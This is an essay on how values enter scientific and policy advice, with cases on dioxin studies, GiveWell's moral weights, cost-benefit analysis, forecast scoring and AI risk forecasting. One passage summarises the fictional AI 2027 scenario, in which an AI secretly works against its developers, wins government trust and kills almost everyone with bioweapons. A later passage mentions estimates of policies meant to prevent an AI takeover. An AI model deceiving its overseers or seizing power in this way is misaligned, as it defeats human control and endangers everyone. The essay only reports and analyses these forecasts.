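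Different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. Dow's team made the first count, a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency made the second in 1980, and seven pathologists made a third in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The seven couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, even with new standards, so they took a majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

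The usual remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. Douglas points out that this couldn't fully work here, because the two higher doses caused liver damage visible on the slides, and most of the borderline growths were in rats given those doses.

The design of the study carried a similar risk. Each group had about 50 female rats, so if the lowest dose raised the cancer rate by one percentage point, it would cause half an extra case of cancer on average. No statistical test would detect that, though the same increase would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Scientists who saw no effect at the lowest dose could conclude either that dioxin is harmless below some threshold or that the study was too small. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States. Bigger studies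 would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Douglas also argues that scientists may not leave the consequences of error to others. Because people take their word as authoritative, scientists are as responsible as anyone else for considering the harm they can foresee an error causing. In her view, scientists may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but never as evidence, so wanting a claim to be true remains a bad reason for believing it.

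### Hedging until nobody doubts it

Betz accepts much of this, but denies that advisers have to choose between plain claims such as "dioxin is carcinogenic" and "dioxin is not carcinogenic". If they did, he thinks the critics would have a very strong case, since neither evidence nor logic can determine how much risk of error is acceptable. Advisers can instead give a range, run several models and report all the results, or say only that something is possible. They can also make a finding conditional on accepting a particular risk of error. Unlike Jeffrey, who offered only probabilities, Betz allows advisers to say that nobody knows enough to give one.

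Douglas argues in later work that even a scientist who reports an uncertainty must judge that the report is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgement too. Betz denies that every hedged statement carries a risk worth worrying about. Nobody weighs the moral consequences of error before stating that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia, although both claims could in principle be false. He thinks advisers can weaken a finding until it is as safe as those claims. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from poorly understood processes to variables with a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

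This approach deals with much of the dioxin case. The seven pathologists could have published their seven separate counts instead of voting. The regulators' advisers could have given two acceptable doses, one that assumes a threshold and one that doesn't, and added that the study could not have detected a small effect.

One difficulty is the number of alternatives. A study with ten two-way choices can be done in 1,024 ways, and no legislator will read that many results. Somebody has to pick the few that matter, meaning those that would change a decision somebody cares about. Another difficulty is that the safest statements are often the least useful. "Pecking deaths may rise" is about as certain as "coal burns", but the egg industry and the hen group could both have written it before doing any research. Betz concedes in a footnote that value-free advice might be harmful in some settings,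 if it led to worse decisions or if policymakers ignored it for being too careful, but he says critics have offered no detailed evidence that this happens.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that even the climate panel can't avoid "translating" its claims. If that is right, hedging reduces the value judgements in a report but doesn't eliminate them. Reducing them would still be worthwhile. Betz himself says that the ideal is something to approach, and that scientists may lack the time or money to find and state every uncertainty.

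Michał Sikorski defends the value-free ideal in *Values Bias and Replicability* (2024), partly on the ground that scientists who let different values guide their methods will get inconsistent results, which adds to science's problem with findings that other teams can't reproduce. The two regulators with thresholds of 10% and 90% are an extreme example of such inconsistency. He recommends Betz's hedging as one of two remedies.

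### Whose values should fill the gaps

When analysts can't avoid a value judgment by hedging, they could use the values of the public or its elected representatives instead of their own. US regulators, for example, have treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the limit for chemicals that damage DNA. A toxicologist can apply that limit while privately thinking it too strict or too lax, and voters who dislike it know who is responsible.

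An analyst who fills a gap with a threshold set by law, and says so, keeps most of what people want from the value-free ideal. Liam Kofi Bright (2018), in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, attributes two reasons for the ideal to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. It preserves public trust in science, and it lets the people best placed to use scientific information do so. Using a legal threshold openly serves both purposes fairly well. Du Bois campaigned for civil rights all his life, so he can hardly have meant that scientists should have no politics.

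The proposal to use the public's values in policy analysis works less well when the public is divided or nobody has asked what it thinks. The public's representatives may also have set no threshold, or set one under pressure from an industry. An effective altruist group that adopted most voters' values in all its work would have to drop much of what it does for foreigners and hens. But it can still use those values in an analysis written for a legislature, and argue elsewhere that the legislature should care more about hens.

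### What a child's life counts for

Effective altruists face this problem in their own cost-effectiveness estimates too. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One averts the deaths of 20 children, and the other doubles the incomes of 1,500 very poor people for a year. More evidence about the programmes isn't enough to determine which does more good, because that also depends on how many income-doublings a child's life is worth. The programmes tie at 75, because 20 × 75 = 1,500, and saving the children does more good only if the number is higher.

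GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donors' money to those it finds most cost-effective, has to choose such a number, which it calls a moral weight. GiveWell (2025) gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 134 to averting the death of a five-year-old. Averting a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for a person over eighty. The weights have changed enough over the years that the ranking of the two invented programmes would have reversed more than once.

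| GiveWell's weights | One child's death averted | 20 deaths averted | Better programme (incomes score 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff values, early 2019 | 48 | 960 | Incomes |
| After a survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya | 100 | 2,000 | Children |
| Current, newborns | 84 | 1,680 | Children |
| Current, five-year-olds | 134 | 2,680 | Children |
| Special rule for income programmes, 2025 | about 50 | about 1,000 | Incomes |

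At first GiveWell tried to avoid choosing between definitions of value. In 2008 it said it preferred to leave major judgement calls to donors where practical, and hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions. Such conditional advice suits a donor who wants to decide, but it doesn't help a fund that has to spend the money, because the fund can't give the same dollar to two programmes. Betz's defence has the same limit because it relies on advisers hedging their statements, and a grant can't be hedged.

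By 2017 GiveWell was inviting all its staff to set their own weights and combining the results. The staff knew the questions well but had limited insight into the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the combined weights could change when someone left. So GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask those people. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a survey of 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents put a higher value on averting deaths, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children's lives far above adults', while the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and set the weight at 100 for both children and adults. It then adjusted for age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors.

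IDinsight thinks this may make GiveWell one of the most democratic private foundations in the world, and it is unusual for a funder to ask. But an analyst still has to decide how to turn the answers into a weight. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that when IDinsight repeated the exercise in Kenya in 2025, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of extra cash recipients would make them choose cash over saving one more child. Taken literally, those answers are infinite, and so is the average. The median is finite, but using it means that the quarter who refused count no more than people who named a large number. An analyst could also drop them as having misunderstood the question, which would lower the weight. IDinsight can't tell whether they hold a deep moral conviction or just reject the premise of the question.

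GiveWell calls its approach to this problem unsatisfactory and describes it as a set of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments. In *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says that these are philosophical questions and that he doesn't think GiveWell has any particular advantage in finding the truth about them.

In September 2025 GiveWell partly returned to the idea of serving donors with different values. It announced that it would fund income programmes that are as cost-effective as its usual recommendations when income gains are given twice their usual weight, so that a life is worth about 50 doublings of income instead of 100 (GiveWell, 2025). It planned to spend up to $10 million this way in the first year, compared with the $397 million it directed to all programmes in 2024. Using two sets of weights at once is inconsistent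 if there is one correct number, but it makes more sense if you are unsure of the number or think that part of the money should follow the values of people who disagree with you.

GiveWell's 2020 weights made three health charities look only 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, while new evidence later led GiveWell to rate GiveDirectly's main programme three to four times as cost-effective as before. This lends some support to Hanson's view that facts usually matter more than values. But the move from 48 to 100 more than doubled the value of saving a child relative to raising incomes, and no study of cash transfers or malaria nets could have settled whether to make that change.

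The published weights also let readers find the judgements they reject. GiveWell assigns a value of 30 to sparing a child a lifetime of disability from clubfoot. Curing five children therefore scores 150, slightly more than saving a five-year-old's life. Some readers will think that absurd, and they can enter their own number and see what changes.

### Why dollars favour the rich

Governments more often compare policies by cost-benefit analysis, which values each effect in money, usually by what people would pay for a benefit or accept as compensation for a harm. Researchers can infer the value of reducing a risk of death from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, or ask people how much they would pay to be safer. This looks neutral because the analyst takes everyone's preferences as they are. Hanson likes economics for this kind of shared standard.

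But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose two people care equally about staying alive. One earns $30,000 a year and the other $600, and each would give up 1% of a year's income to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The first would pay $300 and the second $6. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the "value of a statistical life", which is $3 million for the first person and $60,000 for the second. An analyst who simply added up dollars would save one person like the first rather than 49 like the second.

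The difference arises because a dollar is worth less to the richer person; both people gave up the same share of their income. If paying w from an income of y lowers someone's wellbeing by w/y, and the extra safety raises everyone's wellbeing by k, each person will pay up to w = ky. A person with fifty times the income will therefore pay fifty times as much for the same safety.

Defenders of the method usually say that if the winners from a policy gain more dollars than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers, and that taxes and benefits are the right tools for sharing the gains. That argument is reasonable when somebody actually pays the compensation, but between countries usually nobody does. Governments often avoid the worst results at home by making a good moral decision to use a single value of life for all their citizens.

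GiveWell's unit avoids much of the problem because it counts doublings of income instead of dollars. An extra $300 doubles the income of someone who lives on $300 a year, but raises the income of someone on $30,000 by 1%, or about one-seventieth of a doubling. GiveWell is still considering studies of the value of a statistical life, including a growing number from poorer countries, as evidence about its weights. Using these studies needn't favour the rich. Both people in the example value their lives at 100 years of their own income, so an analyst who uses that ratio instead of the dollar figures will treat them alike.

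Animals fare even worse in cost-benefit analysis, since they can't pay anything. In an analysis of the cage ban, the hens' comfort would normally count only as much as people were willing to pay for it. A group that left this assumption out of its summary would be making a large value judgement, even if the summary contained no evaluative language.

### A recommendation at the end

If an analyst can't remove every value judgement, the next best thing is to help readers find the important ones. One effective altruist with experience of policy advice has suggested a model from the civil service. Roughly the first 85% of a paper for a minister impartially describes the problem, lists possible actions and evaluates their effects. The last 15% recommends one of them as the civil servant's own view. The minister knows the first part is probably somewhat biased, but trusts it enough to make a decision,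 and is free to ignore the second. The same person admitted that the example was somewhat artificial, since much real advice just asks the minister to approve something, and that the case for the model rested on very little evidence and a lot of gut feeling.

The format does solve a real problem. A legislator who cares about the price of eggs but not about hens could use most of the hen group's report and skip the end. The group wouldn't have to pretend to have no opinion, and because it would have to state that opinion, it couldn't pass off a recommendation as a finding. Weber would not have objected in principle, since readers could tell the findings from the recommendation.

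This doesn't remove the authors' judgments from the first 85% of the paper. They choose which options to list, how much evidence to demand for the claim about pecking deaths, and whether to measure the hens' comfort in dollars. They also know what they will recommend while they write the evaluation. A second team could write the evaluation without seeing the recommendation. With less effort, the authors could show where the ranking changes, as it does when a child's life is valued at 75 doublings of income. A reader who values it at 60 would then know that the recommendation doesn't match their own values.

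The civil servant also has advantages that a research group lacks. Ministers can send a paper back with questions, and they have seen other papers from the same office, including some recommending things the civil servants who wrote them can't have liked. A civil servant is supposed to recommend whatever best serves the government's aims, while the hen group would be recommending what serves its own. A legislator who has never heard of the group may well read the recommendation on the last page first and use it to decide how much of the rest to believe.

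## How values enter forecasts

When the hen group writes that a ban would move eight million hens into barns by 2032, it is making a forecast. This looks like the easiest part of the report to keep free of values. The claim is only about what will happen, and people who disagree about whether that would be good can still agree on how to count hens. It can also turn out to be wrong. Nobody will ever announce the correct reading of the borderline slides in the dioxin study, but if the legislature passes the ban, anyone who doubts the group's figure can check it in 2032. (If the ban fails, the forecast never gets a test, which is a common fate for forecasts about policy.)

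Values can still influence which questions people ask, who answers them, what number they give and how they present it. Scoring forecasts for accuracy is supposed to keep values from influencing the number.

### What an exaggeration costs

Many forecasting tournaments use the Brier score. You take the probability a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better.

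Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a serious flu epidemic this winter, but says 40% so that the health ministry will order more vaccine. If the epidemic comes, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't, the score is 0.4² = 0.16. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20.

An honest 20% would have an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. In general, someone who believes p and says q expects a score of

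p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term remains even when the forecaster is honest, because the future is uncertain. The second is the penalty for exaggerating, which is zero only when q = p. So a forecaster who cares only about the score should report the probability they believe.

But small exaggerations add very little to a forecaster's expected penalty, because the increase is the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities. Saying 25% instead of 20% adds only 0.0025. Saying 5% instead of 1% adds 0.0016, though it makes a rare disaster sound five times as likely. A forecaster who thinks a bigger number will save lives may well accept that penalty. Exaggeration also takes a long record to detect. Over 25 questions like the flu one, about five of the events would happen where the forecaster's figures implied ten, and luck alone can account for part of that gap.

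Missing an epidemic is worse than buying vaccine nobody needs, so the ministry has good reason to act on a low probability. This argument from inductive risk doesn't justify reporting a higher probability than the forecaster believes. Suppose the ministry, like the regulator who most feared missing a carcinogen, acts on any probability above 10%. If a forecaster believes 6% but reports 12% out of the same concern, the ministry will buy vaccine that it wouldn't have bought given its own values. The forecaster and the ministry have each added the same precaution, and the ministry can't correct for this because it doesn't know the forecaster exaggerated.

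Extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives to 2100, a 40% forecast of extinction will get a Brier score of 0.16, a 20% forecast will get 0.04, and a forecast of zero will get a perfect score of 0. Only people who took the risk seriously can therefore be penalized, whether or not they were right to. Most forecasters will be dead by then, so the score does little to discourage them from exaggerating the risk to raise alarm or understating it to look sensible.

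### Which questions, and who answers them

A forecasting site could ask whether deaths from pecking will exceed 3% after a cage ban, or whether hens will spend more time dust-bathing. Honest forecasters might answer both questions perfectly, but a legislator who saw only the first would think less of the ban.

The time horizon matters as well. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to work out together why they disagree. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were about 40% and 30%. An editor could use the first pair of numbers to show that experts are hopelessly divided, or the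 second to show that even sceptics are worried.

People also choose whether to become forecasters. Suppose 1,000 people look into the risk of an AI catastrophe, and half of them honestly conclude that it is 1% and half that it is 15%. The average is 8%. If one in 50 of the first group then takes up the subject as a career, and one in five of the second, the field will have 10 people who say 1% and 100 who say 15%, and its average will be nearly 14%. Nobody has exaggerated anything. (The numbers are invented, but it would be odd if people who thought a risk negligible were just as keen to spend their lives on it.)

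The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, illustrates how hard it is to find forecasters without commitments. According to its *About Us* page, the executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for more transparency from AI companies when he left OpenAI and now oversees the group's "research and policy recommendations". Another researcher, Thomas Larsen, founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy. The chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps to manage an investment fund. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the fund was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The critic quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027* suspects a different bias, because someone who leaves OpenAI over safety probably still shares most of OpenAI's assumptions about which safety concerns are legitimate.

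None of this shows that the group's forecasts are wrong. Eli Lifland, another of its researchers, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. The group also got independent forecasts from an outside company, FutureSearch, and offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. These precautions are sensible, but they guard better against mistakes than against a shared outlook.

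Pressure from colleagues is harder to measure. On 18 November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many people revising their AI timelines at once, including the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They were responding to the same report from METR, which evaluates AI systems, so it is natural that they moved together. But they also read one another, and an outsider can't tell how many of them would have moved as far alone. Forecasters who read the same sources provide much less evidence than the same number working independently.

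### What tournaments have found

Before his work on forecasting tournaments, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, which he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Whether they leaned left or right made little difference to their accuracy. How they thought mattered more, and those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. When their forecasts failed, experts often said that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong, excuses that are much harder to make after giving a number and a date.

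There is some evidence that this discipline affects people's politics. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that people who took part in forecasting tournaments ended up with more moderate political attitudes than people who didn't, and attributed more moderate attitudes to the other side. Becoming more moderate doesn't necessarily make someone more accurate, though. Tournament questions also tend to resolve within months, so forecasters soon find out when their loyalties have misled them, whereas people who forecast human extinction don't get that feedback.

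The Forecasting Research Institute studied such questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The long-run questions could not be resolved in time to pay prizes, so the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to take the task seriously, but skill at predicting other participants' answers may not carry over to predicting the future.

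The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the disagreement was partly between people from different social circles.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration gave people more time to understand each other. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. If people gave in to whoever they were talking to, their forecasts should have moved more. Loyalty to one's own side could explain why they didn't, but so could an honest disagreement about the burden of proof. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence of an exception. The worried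 group thought building something cleverer than people was obviously dangerous and wanted strong evidence that it would be safe. A few years of data can do little to settle which starting point is right.

In a 2025 review of the tournament's short-run questions that had resolved, the institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Those forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

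Someone who exaggerates AI progress for bad reasons will also score well when progress turns out to be fast, so a good score doesn't show that the worried people were right and the calm ones were in denial. The review found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-run risk, so it helps little in deciding between 0.38% and 3%. It does seem to count against treating the superforecasters' low numbers as neutral merely because superforecasters had no stake in the subject.

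### Two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* presented a forecast as a story. An invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research. China steals one of its models. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence, but not proof, that its newest AI is secretly working against the people who built it. Somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. Readers then choose between two endings.

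In the race ending, the committee carries on. The AI helps to design its successor, gains the government's trust and runs a growing economy of robots. In 2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. It brings in outside researchers, shuts down the suspect AI and builds models whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) that obeys the committee. Ten to twenty people have power over everyone else, and by good luck they mostly use it well.

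The introduction states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is predictive accuracy. In a box at the fork, the authors add that they would not recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap. But they also make a value judgement there, saying they think the choice to slow down is better than the choice to race. So they endorse the decision but not what the characters do afterward, a distinction readers can easily miss when choosing an ending.

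An advocate at the Center for AI Policy, who wrote the LessWrong series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, thinks the disclaimer makes little difference. The advocate argues that labeling a good ending with a green button and a bad ending with a red one will push readers toward what happens in the good ending, whatever the authors intended. The details are also concrete enough that a particular official, such as the vice president, could imagine carrying them out. The advocate concluded that the main text was an advocacy document, with the research on a secondary page, but meant this as praise and wished more researchers would do the same.

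At least one reader took the scenario that way. When asked what an ordinary person should do if its premises were true, the reader suggested buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, moving to the United States, and publicising *AI 2027* so that politicians would push for the slowdown.

On episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, recorded before the group's next scenario came out, Lifland gave three reasons for writing two endings. The group wanted to know what success would look like, worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and thought two would appeal to a wider audience. The first two reasons concern forecasting, and the third is a harmless one about communication.

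The bigger problem is that *AI 2027* uses different methods for its two endings. Its writers began with the race ending, asking at each point what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same difficult situation and tried to reach a good outcome. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path presented and criticizes the "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Lifland agreed in the interview that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should.

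Suppose the authors thought that slowing down would raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 30%. That would be an excellent reason to slow down, but the typical slowdown would still end in disaster. A reader who sees one slowdown, and sees it succeed, has no way to learn this from the story. (These percentages are invented too.)

If *AI 2027* is advocacy, this may even have led it to advocate a shorter delay than its authors wanted. Lifland said they had tried to write an ending in which solving the technical problem took much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable. In the published story, a few months' delay is enough, while Lifland now thinks that many years are needed to make the risk very small.

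### Which year to put in the title

A forecaster who is uncertain about a date has a whole distribution of possible dates, and has to decide which part to put first. Take an invented forecast for when some AI milestone will arrive:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% |
| 2029 | 11% |
| 2030 | 9% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is the end of 2030, by which time the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2040 is one in four. "Most likely in 2027" and "may not come before 2040" are both honest summaries of this table, but a minister who heard only the first would probably act differently from one who heard only the second.

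*AI 2027* takes its title from the mode of Kokotajlo's forecast rather than the median. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, explained on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. This explanation was public from the start, but the title reached more people. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to more people fixing on that exact year than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median.

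A group also has to decide whose distribution to show. The front page of the group's later forecasting model at first displayed Lifland's numbers. Journalists kept attributing them to Kokotajlo, who is better known, although the page named Lifland next to the graphs, so the group switched to Kokotajlo's. That seems a reasonable way to avoid confusion, but it changed the median date that visitors saw for fully automated coding from 2032 to 2029.

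Choosing the most likely outcome at each step can still produce an unlikely story. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the story without it is slightly less likely than one that includes it. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, but pointed out that each one gives critics something to attack, since that exact event is very unlikely. Worry about looking foolish can therefore make a forecast tamer than the forecaster's beliefs, even if nobody could find an error in any single step.

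### Forecasts that change what they predict

Public forecasts can alter the events they are about. Suppose the chance of a flu epidemic is 40% if nobody prepares, and that each percentage point in the published forecast leads to enough preparation to cut the risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes x%, the risk becomes

40 − x/2.

Suppose publishing a forecast of x% lowers the risk of illness from 40% to (40 − x/2)%, because people believe it. Publishing 40% brings the risk down to 20%, and publishing 20% brings it down to 30%, so both forecasts are wrong. The only accurate forecast is about 27%, the solution to x = 40 − x/2. A forecaster who wants a good score should publish 27%, but one who wants fewer people to get ill should prefer 40%.

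The solution is to publish a conditional forecast, "40% if nobody prepares", which was true all along and shows the ministry why it should act. But if the ministry does act, the condition won't be met, so nobody will be able to score the forecast.

If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers withdraw their money and it fails. If the forecaster instead announces that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether it would be good for the bank to survive.

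A forecast of an arms race may help cause one. Officials in Washington who read that China will race toward superintelligence have a reason to speed up, and Chinese officials who see them speed up have a reason to do the same. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered this objection in a footnote to *AI 2027*. They wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "we emphatically are not doing this", because they hoped the events they described would not happen.

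That deals with wishful forecasting, but someone who hopes a forecast won't come true may have a motive to exaggerate it so that people will prevent it. There is no sign that the authors did this. They published medians later than the year in their title, and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, if anything placed some developments too late. It had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but the restrictions came in late 2022. Still, the footnote doesn't rule out that kind of bias, since a sincere alarmist could have written it too.

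*AI 2027* has probably affected the events it predicted, at least slightly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance read it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published a grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, and Alexander credits the scenario with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. The later predictions will be harder to grade. If the companies slow down in 2027 partly because their staff read the scenario, the forecast will look too fast, and nobody will be able to say how much of the error came from the scenario's success in influencing them rather than from poor forecasting.

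### From prediction to recommendation

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and drops the disclaimer. Its announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. The plan relies on an international deal and a slowdown that each side can verify. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list.

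A recommendation this detailed still contains forecasts. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Lifland that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* combined a forecast of what governments would do with wishful thinking about the technical problem, and that *AI 2040* reversed this by combining wishes about governments with a forecast of technical progress. Lifland thought that was a good way to put it. Readers need to know which parts are forecasts and which are wishes, because they should judge them differently. *AI 2040* would not be mistaken if the US government never behaved as it does in the scenario, but it would be if the government did behave that way and the technical problems took thirty years to solve instead of ten.

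The boundary between values and forecasts isn't always clear, even to a careful reader. Plan A describes its plan as "plausible enough to aim for", which is a forecast about politics. One commenter on the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view by 2028, and never considers that the US government might take over the AI companies instead. If something like that is much more likely than a deal, Plan A may not be a good plan, even if its outcome would be good.

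Since then the group has recommended policies quite freely. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent "the better part of a week" on tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. They said they were concentrating only on minimising existential risk and that there could be other reasons to slow AI down, so a reader who cares more about jobs or the cost of medical research can see which premise to replace.

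### Two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Other research at Anthropic would continue during the delay. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it described this estimate as probably slightly too low.

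The estimate itself contains no value judgment. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could welcome it as proof that little is lost by delaying, while someone who wants AI research to stop could cite it as proof that the delay would achieve little. The post adds a judgment by calling Amodei's proposals "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" in its subtitle and recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

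The choice of question also favours one way of looking at the delay. Amodei said the six weeks were for security and alignment. Knowing how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive reveals very little about whether the model will be harder to steal or better behaved by then. A forecaster who mainly cared about security and alignment would have asked a different question, and might have published a number that made the delay look much better.

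Several people published estimates of this kind within a few weeks. Amodei had also proposed a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of this waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of their own proposal to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable.

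| Measure | Median or central forecast | How the authors describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | "less of a big deal" than a 14-day wait |
| 14-day waiting period (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, of nearly all office work 4 weeks later | "non-negligible" |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period (Lifland) | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | "helpful", but should be longer |
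| 60-day waiting period (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence 126 days later | "only" |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion a year later | "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover |

The descriptions are consistent even though they don't follow the length of the delays, because each writer was comparing the delay with something different. Lifland called two to four weeks "non-negligible" when judging a voluntary experiment by one company. Gould and Bostock used "only" for a delay of four months (126 days) because they had in mind Amodei's remark that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean thought a year was probably not enough because they wanted time to prevent a takeover.

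If Gould and Bostock had included the comparison behind "only" in their title, it would have been close to conditional advice: if you want an extra year, a 60-day wait gets you about a third of it. Readers who want a year would learn that they need something stronger, while those who think even four months is too long could use the same figure to argue against the wait.

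## What advocacy does to a researcher's credibility

Lifland's post about Anthropic's delay included both an estimate and a recommendation. A reader who thinks pausing AI research would be a mistake might doubt the estimate too, and wonder whether Lifland chose assumptions that make six weeks look insignificant. Probably the most common practical argument for keeping quiet is that audiences trust researchers' facts less once the researchers take a position.

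Social scientists have tested whether advocacy damages a researcher's credibility, mostly on climate scientists and mostly in the United States. They have looked at three outcomes: trust in the researcher, trust in the researcher's whole field, and support for the policy. A loss of trust in the field would also harm colleagues who never agreed to the advocacy. Each outcome can change without the others. For example, a researcher who calls for a ban on cages might lose some trust and still win votes for the ban.

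Many of the studies report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If one scientist's ratings average 0.1 standard deviations higher than another's, a randomly chosen rating of the first will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the second about 53% of the time. That rises to about 64% at 0.5 standard deviations and about 73% at 0.85.

### Coal plants, nuclear plants and flu shots

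John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014. One of the team describes it in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* (The Conversation). More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the six versions of the post, in which Wilson reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different proposals, called for action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

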